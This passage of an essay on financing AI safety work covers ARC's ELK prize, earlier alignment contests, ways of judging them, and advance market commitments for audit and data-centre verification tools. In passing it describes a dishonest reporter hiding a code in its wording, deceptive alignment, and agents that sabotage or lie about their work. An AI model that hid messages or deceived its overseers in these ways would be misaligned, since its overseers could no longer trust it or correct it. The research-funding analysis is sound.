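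Any method that passed would earn $5,000. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea it had not considered, if the idea looked promising enough or took a new insight to break. It also planned awards between those amounts, including some for new counterexamples.

This was a clever way to reduce the hold-up problem. Entrants knew which objections they had to overcome, and if ARC rejected a method because of a listed counterexample, the entrant could check whether the counterexample applied. Entrants could also send in a rough outline to find out whether it was likely to qualify before spending weeks on it. If several people sent similar ideas, ARC could publish a counterexample that all later entries would have to handle. But ARC kept the final decision to itself and warned that the rules were not fully precise.

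The drawback is that a method could win even if ARC needed only one more thought to break it.

### One proposal and its counterexample

Sam Marks proposed that an honest reporter's answers should change smoothly as the world changes. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond. On the first attempt the screen takes one second to go up, on the second half a second, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers for both. The human simulator says the diamond is gone for each of the first nine attempts, then says it is safe for the tenth. A training method could penalise the reporter for changing its answers a lot when the world has changed only a little.

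The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. Comparing the predictor's internal states can be misleading. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a predictor that stores what it knows as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to one sentence hardly changes the list, but it could mean that the diamond has been stolen rather than kept safe. With such a predictor, the direct translator's answers also change sharply between similar internal states, so the penalty may favour the human simulator. ARC considered requiring a smoother internal representation, but small changes in the world can have abrupt effects too. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can leave it somewhere completely different a few seconds later.

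ARC hadn't seen a version of the idea that avoided these problems. Marks still won $20,000, the highest amount it paid for any proposal.

### Deciding whether a counterexample is new

The most popular strategy was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could get around this by hiding a code in its choice of words. ARC thought such codes would essentially always be possible, so it gave proposals that failed for this reason only an honourable mention.

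Some entrants blocked the code by limiting the reporter to a few possible answers and requiring its answers to be consistent. To break these versions, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide information in facts nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial new assumption, so it awarded prizes. An entrant therefore got $1,000 or at least $5,000 depending on whether ARC thought an objection added something substantial.

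Another group of proposals limited which parts of the predictor the reporter could read. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found a counterexample to some of them that had the same structure as one on its list but was not technically the same, and it called the right decision in these cases ambiguous. ARC rarely had to settle the question, because most of the proposals had other elements that required a more complex counterexample.

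### What the prize bought

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC said it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no doubt made mistakes that it didn't have time to correct. It also warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign that a proposal had little value.

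The average award fell over the contest. *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports $70,000 in awards for the first 30 proposals, or about $2,300 per proposal. The other 167 received about $1,200 on average. Later entries had more counterexamples to overcome and may have been worse, so the difference doesn't prove that ARC became stricter. A funder could test whether judges become stricter by mixing a few early entries, without names or scores, into the last batch and having the judges score them again.

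The contest produced no solution, since ARC had a counterexample to each of the main strategies. ARC found several perspectives, tricks and counterexamples it hadn't seen before, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. Its results list 16 people or teams under the strategy of making the reporter useful to another AI. If each eligible entrant received the $5,000 minimum, ARC paid at least $75,000 for variations on that strategy.

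That looks wasteful if the aim was to buy ideas, but less so if it was to find researchers. ARC, which was about a year old and had two researchers, ran the contest largely to find people it might hire. Two people who independently have the same good idea may both be worth hiring. One winner, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC and wrote some of its 2026 work on estimating what networks do. Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, later became a lead author of Anthropic's auditing game. Both might have entered the field anyway, and several other winners were already working in it, including Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind.

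If the average proposal took 20 hours, the prize money also bought about 4,000 hours of work on a dense technical problem, at roughly $70 an hour. But entrants spent many of those hours rediscovering what ARC already knew.

Later in 2022, ARC turned to a different approach to ELK: detecting when a model produces a familiar output for an unusual reason, such as a picture of a diamond that comes from a tampered camera. This requires an explanation of how the network normally produces that output, and the search for such explanations eventually led to the 2026 contest. Researchers at EleutherAI made ELK easier to test by training models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, then trying to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they didn't need a panel to judge whether a method worked.

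### Earlier and later contests

Two other contests asked for conceptual work on alignment and left the decision to experts.

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Money paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2018 | About 100 | $60,000 over four rounds | About $600 |
| ELK prize, 2022 | 197 | $274,000 | About $1,400 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | 118 | $61,000, plus honourable mentions of $1,000 | About $560 |

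The AI Alignment Prize accepted almost any technical, philosophical or strategic idea. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported over 40 entries in the first round and tripled the planned prize money to $15,000. They disliked one entrant's overall proposal but awarded it $2,000 because they found the philosophical ideas behind it intriguing. Entries fell over the four rounds, from 40 to 37, 12 and then 10, according to LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*.

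Mowshowitz and Slepnev cited this decline as their reason for ending the prize in their *Announcement* of the last winners. In the discussion that followed, people disagreed about the cause. One organiser thought the prize offered too little money and prestige, but doubted that more money would help, because it would mostly attract bad entries. One winner guessed that the polish of earlier winning entries had discouraged newcomers. Others thought the prize mainly rewarded established researchers for work they would have done anyway.

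That last complaint is only partly fair. Scott Garrabrant, who won the first round, said his essay on the ways a measure can go wrong had been 20% finished for months, and that he probably wouldn't have completed it without the prize. Another winner had developed an idea in his spare time while studying something else. In the third round, the Mowshowitz and Slepnev prize gave $7,500 to Vanessa Kosoy for an essay setting out a research agenda, which she would probably have written much later or not at all without the prize. In 2023 the nonprofit ALTER offered $50,000 for the best contribution to that same agenda, along with a possible research job. A small prize may therefore have had a lasting effect by getting Kosoy to write down what she was already thinking.

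One commenter suggested splitting the prize into a prestigious annual award for the best work and a fund that would pay for every entry that was good enough. The fund would deduct any salary or grant the author had already received for the work. This deduction would direct more of the money to work that nobody else was paying for, but it would penalise people who were honest about their other funding.

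The AI Alignment Awards asked for short essays on two specific problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was how to make a capable system accept being shut down. The organisers mainly wanted to reach people who had never done alignment research. They advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000, and the largest they paid was $16,000.

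Several researchers objected to the judges. One skimmed the four judges' records and found that together they had a single first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference. Another worried that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small community would look suspicious to outsiders, even if the decisions were fair. A third asked how modest proposals would fare, since two of the judges seemed to believe that alignment needed a scientific revolution. The organisers replied that very few people had thought hard about these problems and nobody had defined them well enough to write precise criteria.

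The judges' comments suggest that they paid mostly for understanding of the problem. John Wentworth wrote that one $11,000 winner's proposal wasn't particularly promising, but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. Rewarding understanding makes sense for a contest meant to find researchers, but someone who expected the money to go to the most useful method might feel misled.

Even a contest like this can produce a result that anyone can check. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for using an example with four made-up actions to prove that two sensible-looking rules for how an agent should choose conflict with each other. The first rule says that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one that achieves its goals better on average. The second says that the agent prefers one action to another if it is better both when the agent is shut down and when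 it isn't.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first rule makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C and D to A. Together these preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can follow both rules. A reader can verify this in a minute, but only someone who knows the shutdown problem can judge whether it is important. According to AI Alignment Awards, the judge Nate Soares expected the result to be useful for analysing proposed solutions.

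Judges can also reward views that they or their colleagues find uncomfortable. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, held an AI risk essay contest and gave a $37,500 second prize to an essay arguing that deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely by default. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid being changed, is one of the main worries of the researchers Open Philanthropy funds. A funder worried that its panel is insular could ask the judges to reward the best challenge to their own beliefs.

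### Martian's attempt to make the judging more concrete

Martian, a company that works on interpretability, announced a $1 million prize in 2025 that combined grants for promising research with awards for finished work. The prize was for progress on four weaknesses of interpretability research: explanations often don't generalise beyond the examples researchers used to find them, engineers rarely find the explanations useful, the explanations cover only part of what a model does, and the methods don't scale to the largest models.

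These goals are nearly as broad as those of the older contests, but Martian asked people to work on models that write code. A program is much easier to analyse precisely than a conversation. Researchers can run it, inspect each step, and test whether a proposed explanation of the model predicts what the model will write next. This gives experts more evidence, but their judgement is still needed because Martian planned to assess each paper by how much progress it could make on the four problems.

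Martian also warned against "grading on a curve", or comparing a new interpretability method only with other interpretability methods. If all of them are weak, the best one may still be useless. Martian wanted comparisons with simple alternatives, such as changing the prompt or retraining the model. A funder could apply the same standard to conceptual work by asking judges whether the best entry improves on what researchers believed before the contest.

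### Larger prizes and bigger disputes

Most entrants will tolerate a fuzzy decision when $5,000 is at stake, but they are much less likely to when the prize is very large.

The longitude prize had a numerical target for accuracy, but its judges and John Harrison still disagreed about whether he had won. The 1714 Act also required a method to be practicable and useful at sea. Harrison's watch was accurate enough on a voyage to Barbados in 1764, but the commissioners would pay him only half the reward until he showed that other watchmakers could copy it. Their concern was reasonable, because a single watch was not much use to a navy. But Harrison believed he had already met the conditions, and one of the commissioners, the Astronomer Royal Nevil Maskelyne, favoured a rival method based on the Moon. The judges could have avoided much of the argument by stating from the start how many copies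 they wanted and who had to make them. An alignment funder might state in advance that it will pay only after another team gets the method working, and exclude judges who are promoting a competing approach.

Some people have proposed enormous prizes for solving alignment itself. The funder can avoid paying unless somebody succeeds, but only if the judges never award the prize for a failed solution. The funder also has to keep the money available, and a badly chosen question could waste the time of thousands of researchers.

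In a quick study from 2022, Rethink Priorities considered a prize of up to $1 billion. It guessed that a reasonably successful contest might attract 175,000 hours of research, half of what it estimated the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics attract in a year. At $1 billion, that would cost about $5,700 an hour. A $100 million prize might attract nearly as much work. These numbers are very rough, and the mathematics prizes had the advantage of well-defined problems and great prestige.

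The study's main objection was that alignment researchers did not agree on a question worth that much money. It also credited Mark Xu, one of ARC's two researchers at the time of the ELK prize, with the point that outsiders need a clearer standard than approval from five alignment researchers. Delaney's proposed panel has the same problem. Several prizes of around $10 million, each aimed at a different group such as mathematicians or philosophers, seem better than one huge prize, because the funder could learn from the first before announcing the second.

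### Does ranking avoid the problem?

With a relative prize, the funder knows in advance how much it will pay, but the prize's usefulness still depends on how well the judges can rank the entries.

Suppose the entries' true quality and the judges' errors both follow a normal distribution, and let r be the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality. With 100 entries, the winner will on average be

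2.5r

standard deviations better than the average entry. Perfect judges have an r of 1, so their winner is 2.5 standard deviations above average. If r is 0.3, the winner is only 0.75 above, which is a level that nearly a quarter of the entries would exceed. Two independent judges with an r of 0.3 would agree about which of two entries is better 53% of the time, the same rate that Baig and colleagues found among safety researchers before they discussed their scores.

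More judges help a lot if their errors are independent. The average score of k equally good judges has a correlation with true quality of

√[kr² / (1 + (k − 1)r²)].

If each judge's scores have a correlation of r = 0.3 with the true quality of the entries, the average score of five judges has a correlation of about 0.58, and the winning entry is expected to be 1.4 standard deviations better than average. With ten judges, the winner is expected to be 1.8 standard deviations better than average. Adding judges helps less if they have similar training and make the same mistakes, and it doesn't help at all if r is zero.

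Relative prizes limit how much a funder can lose, but they don't make up for judges who can't recognise good work. They may also be less attractive to serious researchers, who have to worry about luck as well as competition. The funder can reserve the right to withhold the prize if all the entries are weak, but it then needs an absolute standard again.

### Designing a better contest

Publishing counterexamples is probably the best feature of the ELK prize. It gives entrants a fairly clear target, stops the funder from paying repeatedly for ideas that fail in a known way, and leaves a useful record even if nobody wins. It suits problems where one possible failure is enough to reject a method. A strategy paper about how AI development might go is harder to judge this way, because it can be valuable despite an obvious exception.

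The funder could also pay people to find new counterexamples. ARC's staff had to judge the entries and think of ways to break them, and a good idea could fail to win just because the staff misunderstood it. In a tournament, one person would propose a method, another would try to break it, and a third would judge the exchange. Proposers would compete with each other, as would critics. A proposer facing a weak critic would have an unfair advantage, so each judge could watch two proposers face the same two critics, which takes four debates instead of two but makes the comparison much fairer.

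As with bounties, a critic who finds a flaw provides much better evidence than one who finds none. AI critics could add many cheap attempts, but there is less reason to trust them with informal arguments than with formal problems like ARC's conjecture, which an OpenAI model refuted.

A funder could test its judges by planting a few entries with subtle flaws that experts have already confirmed. If the judges give these entries high scores, the funder should hire different judges or offer less money. The planted entries would need to resemble the real ones, and the organisers should state in the rules that some entries are tests. The test would measure the judges' ability to notice known flaws, which may be greater than their ability to notice new ones.

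Hiding entrants' names takes little effort and seems worthwhile, particularly in a contest meant to find newcomers. Under an early version of the AI Alignment Awards rules, students and then senior researchers would grade entries blind. Half the score was for explaining how a proposal addresses the problem, and a quarter each was for understanding the problem and admitting limitations. Blind review won't always work in a small field where people recognise each other's ideas. It also makes early feedback harder to give, although one person could talk to the entrants while others judged their work.

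Conflicts of interest need a separate rule. ARC would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 in the first round, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. One team that won an AI Alignment Award included an adviser to the awards project, and the organisers split the money among his three teammates. Under the second arrangement, the judges still assess a colleague's work, so excluding such entries is safer.

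Partial awards make more sense for conceptual problems than a single large prize, because most useful contributions will be a new objection or a clearer definition. They also let newcomers earn something before they can compete with professionals. A funder could avoid paying repeatedly for the same idea by splitting one award among everyone who submitted it. A funder looking for people to hire should instead give each of them a full award, because their submissions are evidence of their ability. It could also offer the best entrants a few months' salary to continue their work, without asking a panel to decide whether they have solved anything.

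## Advance market commitments for safety tools and evaluations

Prizes and bounties pay for a result even if nobody uses it, whereas an advance market commitment (AMC) pays only when buyers take a finished product. An AMC could be useful for auditing tools and monitoring devices, which don't improve safety until somebody installs them. The best-studied AMC paid for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia and meningitis in young children.

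### How the vaccine commitment worked

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment (AMC) for pneumococcal vaccines. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, ran the programme and describes its terms in *How the pneumococcal AMC works*. The World Bank took the donors' payments onto its own balance sheet, which made the pledge more credible.

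WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* set concrete requirements for a vaccine but left the method to manufacturers. The vaccine had to cover the strains that caused at least 60% of serious infections in the target region, including three named strains. It had to be about as safe as the existing vaccine, need no more than three doses in a baby's first year, and keep for at least 24 months in a refrigerator. Manufacturers could show that it worked by comparing the immune response it produced with the response to a licensed vaccine, so they didn't have to wait years to count deaths.

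An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met the specification, which reduced the hold-up problem.

A qualifying manufacturer signed a ten-year contract to supply a fixed number of doses a year at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it could collect part of the $1.5 billion, in proportion to its share of the 200 million doses a year that Gavi wanted. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, so it could collect up to $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 per dose, so GSK received $7.00 for each of roughly the first 64 million doses and no more than $3.50 after that. The higher early price helped repay the cost of research and factories, and the cap kept the vaccine affordable later.

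Tying the subsidy to capacity mattered because, without that rule, a manufacturer with no competitors could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) models a single manufacturer and finds that it would supply 200 million doses a year with the rule and 55 million without it.

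The programme also required real demand. Countries had to ask for the vaccine and pay part of the price, although the poorest paid only $0.20 a dose. Manufacturers had to deliver whatever countries ordered, up to the agreed amount, but Gavi did not have to buy it all, which left manufacturers with a serious risk. In Snyder and colleagues' model, a manufacturer would not take part if full demand and no demand were equally likely. UNICEF, which bought the vaccines for Gavi, therefore guaranteed to buy at least 20% of GSK's promised supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. In the model, guarantees of that size were enough to make taking part worthwhile.

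The $1.5 billion covered only the top-up. If countries took every dose GSK had promised, the company would earn nearly $1.3 billion over ten years at the maximum price, with less than a fifth of that coming from the AMC fund. An AMC therefore also needs buyers who will keep purchasing after the subsidy runs out.

### What the vaccine commitment achieved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines. Kremer, Levin and Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, each year of healthy life saved cost about $83, which is very low.

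It is much harder to say how many of those lives the AMC itself saved. The three economists helped design it but acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Their best comparison is with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought that vaccine over a similar period without an AMC. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

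This comparison uses only two vaccines. Snyder and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that a change in funding priorities and early safety concerns may have slowed the rotavirus vaccine. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the 2020 paper, calls for checks on how robust that paper's estimates are.

The AMC probably did little for research. A vaccine against seven strains had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and two improved versions were already in late development when the donors made their pledge. In Statecraft's interview *How to Shape a Market*, Snyder says that companies would probably have finished that research anyway because they could sell the result to rich countries. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, is harsher, arguing that choosing a disease with an existing vaccine was a mistake.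 It reports that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, and that shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

MSF also considers the price too high. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one company would probably have taken less, but argue that overpaying was a much smaller risk than getting no vaccine. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% chance that the manufacturers would refuse the lower price. The price eventually fell. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020) reproduces Gavi's announcement of a $2.00 dose from the Serum Institute of India, the third manufacturer to qualify.

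There is decent evidence that an advance market commitment can get companies to produce more of something they already know how to make. There is much less evidence that it can get them to invent something, which is what a funder would need for most safety products.

### Which products suit an AMC

Economists first had malaria in mind for the AMC, but Snyder explains that it was a poor choice for a pilot because the science was so difficult. An AMC that doubled the chance of a vaccine from 10% to 20% would be a great achievement, but four times out of five there would still be no vaccine and the pilot would look like a failure. A first AMC for "a tool that finds any hidden goal" would have the same problem.

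Snyder considers cancer and Alzheimer's disease bad targets for a different reason. The need is enormous, but a company with a good Alzheimer's drug would earn large profits without help, and governments already spend heavily on the research. An AMC is most useful when a product's value to society would far exceed its sales revenue.

If a safety product passes that test, the funder can then check that it can write a specification for the product, that someone independent of the seller can test it, and that buyers would actually use it. The funder can also check that the cost of supplying the product grows with the quantity, because otherwise a payment per unit makes little sense.

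| Product | Specification | Independent tester | Buyers | Cost of each extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit software | Possible for planted flaws, hard for natural ones | Possible | A few AI companies and outside auditors | Almost nothing |
| Third-party evaluations | Easy for the work, hard for its quality | Difficult, since the product is itself a test | AI companies, perhaps reluctantly | High, mostly skilled labour |
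| Secure computing hardware | Mostly possible | Professional attackers | Governments and AI companies | High |
| Devices that verify what a data centre is running | Mostly possible | Professional attackers whom both sides trust | Very few without a law or treaty | Moderate to high |

Audit software has nothing like the immune-response test. Medical researchers had good evidence that a strong immune response meant protection from disease, but a tool's success at finding planted flaws would be a weak reason to subsidise thousands of sales.

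Payment per unit suits third-party evaluations better, because testing a second model takes nearly as much skilled work as testing the first. There is also some demand for these evaluations. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House that centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. But the agreement is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

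The market for secure hardware looks more like the one for Alzheimer's drugs, because buyers already have a reason to pay. An AI company could lose a great deal of money if somebody stole its best model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for resisting attacks by the most capable governments and concludes that builders could use proven technology. Governments are the most likely early customers, and they can simply order what they want.

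### Verifying what a data centre is running

Delaney's suggested AMC for data-centre devices would support a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit existing data centres to inference (running finished AI models rather than training new ones). If rival governments agreed to limit training, each would want to check that the other's "inference-only" data centres were not being used to train models.

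One way to check is with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. In the procedure Cankaya describes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the operator declares what its chips are doing, and the taps record the time of each message and a hash that identifies its contents without revealing them. The operator keeps the messages and has to produce them if an inspector asks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds that inspectors could check a random sample of the records, which would keep the cost down.

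Cankaya estimates that taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on the much faster connections inside it would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%. Most of the components exist, but nobody has settled how to stop an operator from hiding information in the timing of messages, or whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time.

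*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules about data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That would make the verification tools closer to ready than a malaria vaccine was, but further off than the pneumococcal vaccines, which were already in clinical trials. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) find that the best design for an AMC depends heavily on the product's stage of development. If the product is nearly ready, the funder mainly needs to pay for capacity. If it is further off, the funder also has to leave the developer enough profit to justify the research.

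### An illustrative commitment

Suppose a foundation wants 2,000 kits that make existing data centres inference-only, each covering one megawatt of computing. Assume that a data centre costs $40 million per megawatt including its chips, so Cankaya's range for internal taps comes to between $80,000 and $600,000 per kit. The foundation might require that a kit:

- fits an existing data centre without replacing the AI chips
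- slows inference by no more than 5%
- detects at least 95 of 100 training runs that the testers hide among ordinary work, and raises a false alarm on no more than 1% of the ordinary work
- withstands three professional attack teams, each with three months, $1 million and the full design, who try to train a model undetected or steal the operator's data
- costs the buyer no more than $200,000

An independent laboratory runs the tests, and the foundation sets aside $5 million for them. A qualifying seller must offer its share of the 2,000 kits at the capped price of $200,000 each. The foundation adds $200,000 for each of the first 500 sold, so the seller gets $400,000 for each of those and $200,000 for each of the rest. As in the vaccine programme, a seller that promises half the kits can collect at most half of the $100 million in top-ups.

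The foundation also guarantees sales of at least 100 kits. If buyers have taken fewer than 100 within a year of the first kit qualifying, the foundation buys the rest at $400,000 each and lends them to universities and government laboratories for trials.

| What happens | Foundation pays | Buyers pay |
|---|---|---|
| No kit qualifies within four years | Up to $5 million | Nothing |
| A kit qualifies, but AI companies refuse to buy | $45 million | Nothing |
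| AI companies buy 300 kits in the first year, then stop | $65 million | $60 million |
| AI companies buy all 2,000, including 100 in the first year | $105 million | $400 million |

The foundation could owe at most $125 million, if it had to buy all 100 guaranteed kits and AI companies later took at least 400 more. It would need to put that sum in trust at the start, or sellers might doubt that it would pay.

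The guarantee can determine whether a seller invests. Imagine a start-up that must spend $50 million on development and a factory, and then $150,000 to make each kit. It is confident of passing the tests, but sees only a one in five chance that AI companies will want all 2,000 kits, and otherwise expects no sales at all. Without the guarantee, it would expect to earn $40 million after production costs, too little to recover the $50 million. The guarantee raises its expected earnings to $60 million, so it goes ahead.

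AI companies might have no reason to buy the kit. At $200,000 per megawatt, it adds only 0.5% to the cost of a data centre, but the company can no longer use that data centre for training. The top-up goes to the seller, so it doesn't compensate the company for that loss. A larger top-up would attract more sellers without giving AI companies a reason to buy.

Ammann and Dalrymple are more optimistic in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. They argue that developers want to make credible claims about their models, data-centre providers want to prove that customers' work is secure, and customers want to know they are getting the model they paid for. Those are good reasons to buy some kind of verification device, but not necessarily one that prevents training. A foundation could test whether companies would buy that kind by asking them to sign conditional orders before it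 commits any money.

Governments are in a better position to take on this risk. Snyder and colleagues argue that whoever has the most control over demand should insure the others in case it doesn't appear. For vaccines, that was Gavi and its donors, who could help countries introduce them. Only governments can sign a treaty or make verification a condition of running a large data centre, so ideally they should provide most of the guarantee. If a government passed a law requiring verification and gave a few years' notice, the kits might not need a subsidy.

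### Software costs almost nothing to copy

The vaccine AMC capped the later price near the cost of making another dose. The same rule would make the later price of audit software almost zero. The funder would in effect be paying for the software once and then giving it away, which it could do much more simply with a prize.

Paying per use would also invite fraud. Suppose a fund paid $1,000 whenever a company audited a model with an approved tool, and each audit used $1 of computing. A seller and a colluding customer could run the tool 100,000 times over a weekend and claim $100 million. This would be harder with vaccines because someone has to make and ship each dose.

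Counting customers instead of uses would not help much, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. If a tool cost $10 million to develop and had five likely customers, the top-up would have to be around $2 million per customer, and one company's decision not to buy could ruin the seller.

### Specifications that age within months

The first manufacturers to sign vaccine contracts did so three years after the donors made their pledge, and promised to supply the same product for ten more years. AI changes too quickly for such a schedule. An audit specification written in 2023 would probably have dealt with chatbots that answer questions, but by 2026 companies also needed to audit agents that work unsupervised for hours.

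The funder could require sellers to requalify every six months on newly released models. But if the funder can make the test harder whenever it likes, it can avoid paying, and sellers will worry about hold-up again. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rule for choosing new test models at the start, let the independent tester apply it, and keep every approved tool eligible for at least a year.

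Hardware should become outdated only slightly more slowly. Cankaya expects tapping copper cables to require at least a year of preparation before manufacturing starts, and the industry may have moved to faster connections by then. The illustrative commitment's four-year deadline might therefore be too long for any specification that names particular cables or speeds. It would be better to specify what a kit must detect and let the testers use current equipment.

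### Companies may prefer the tool that finds least

A health ministry wants the vaccine that prevents the most disease, but an AI company choosing an auditor has mixed motives, because a thorough audit could delay a product or give a regulator a reason to act. If two tools both meet the minimum standard, and one finds 60% of planted flaws while the other finds 90%, some companies might prefer the first. An AMC would then pay more to the seller of the weaker tool. The subsidy would strengthen sellers' incentive to be lenient, since they would earn it by pleasing the companies they were supposed to examine.

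Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings turned out to be very risky. Under the White House accord, AI companies will also hire their own auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are separately planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The people who run it may set demanding standards, but they will be assessing the companies that created it.

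It isn't clear yet how strongly AI companies will act on the incentive to choose lenient tools. They have good reasons to want thorough tools for private use, because an agent that sabotages its work or lies about it is a bad product. Leniency is a bigger danger when the results go to the public or a regulator. A funder could therefore worry less about leniency when subsidising internal diagnostic tools than when subsidising audits that decide whether a company may release a model.

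For those audits, the simplest remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. An independent body could assign auditors at random from an approved list and pay them from a common fund. It could also slip models with planted flaws into their normal work and drop auditors who miss too many. If companies insist on choosing, the funder could at least publish each tool's detection rate and pay a larger top-up for tools with higher rates. The seller of the 90% tool might then earn enough from fewer sales to stay in business.

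### Other ways to pay, and what exists so far

For audit software, a prize with open release seems better than an AMC. The funder pays once for a tool that passes hidden tests, and anyone can use it. Unlike an AMC, the prize doesn't depend on demand for the tool, so the tool might win $10 million and then sit unused. The funder could hold back half the prize until several independent auditors had used the tool for a year and would recommend it.

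A subscription suits third-party evaluations. The funder pays an evaluator a fixed annual fee to be ready to test any major model at short notice, regardless of how many tests it runs. *The Case for More Pull Financing* (Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué, 2023) includes subscriptions among pull mechanisms, and health economists have proposed them for new antibiotics, which doctors should use as little as possible. An evaluator with a subscription doesn't need to please any particular AI company. But it has little reason to work hard once the fee is secure, so renewal should depend on how well it does on models with known flaws.

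For secure hardware, the three-question framework favours an ordinary procurement contract if a government is the main buyer and knows which firms could do the work.

An AMC for verification devices is plausible, but probably premature. Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué recommend AMCs where firms can already develop a product and make it at scale, but the market would pay them too little. Verification devices still need working demonstrations. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology would take one to two years to get ready, and its author recently recommended grants to organisations building it. A funder could learn from those grants which specifications are realistic before committing $125 million to one. Push and pull funding can also work together later, as when the Serum Institute developed its vaccine with substantial push funding and then sold it through the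 AMC.

As of early December 2026, no one appeared to have made an advance market commitment (AMC) for an AI safety product. AMCs are rare in every field. The Center for Global Development (CGD) reported in August that only a handful had followed in the 17 years since the pneumococcal vaccine AMC. The best known is Frontier, a commitment led by Stripe to buy $1.8 billion of permanent carbon removal. CGD also offered the new AI philanthropists a list of pull mechanisms worth $10 billion to $12 billion. The list covered vaccines, diagnostics, water sensors and livestock emissions, but not AI safety.

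CGD blames the shortage on high costs, slow design work and a lack of institutions that can run such programmes. It proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to hold the money, write standard contracts and arrange independent testing. AI safety funders could use one too, since a seller planning a factory needs to know the money will still be there in four years. But the bank would not solve the harder problem of finding customers. A foundation could start on that now by drafting a specification for a verification kit and asking governments and AI companies how many they would buy.

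## Paying later, when the value of the work is clearer

A hindsight prize pays researchers several years later for whatever work judges decide turned out to be valuable. Unlike sellers under an AMC, the researchers don't know from the start what they have to produce, but the funder doesn't have to write a specification and the judges have much more evidence. By 2032, for example, a panel could check which of two theories from 2027 about why models deceive had better predicted the behaviour of later models.

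A commenter on Delaney's essay proposed a "Rolling Hindsight" prize, in which ten successive juries would judge each year's work, the first a year later and the last ten years later. Each jury would give $10 million to whoever did most to make things go well in that year, or split it among several projects. Ten years of work, starting in 2027, would require 100 awards totaling $1 billion, with the last award in year 20. A funder earning 5% a year could cover this by setting aside about $600 million at the start.

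Repeated judging limits the harm from any one mistake, and work whose value takes seven years to appear could still win money from the last few juries. But later juries might copy earlier ones, and in the busiest year ten juries would have to sit at once. "Making things go well" is also so vague that researchers would mostly be guessing what the jurors like. The commenter accepted this and thought the design depended on choosing the juries well and getting them to describe what they would reward.

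### What happened when Optimism tried it

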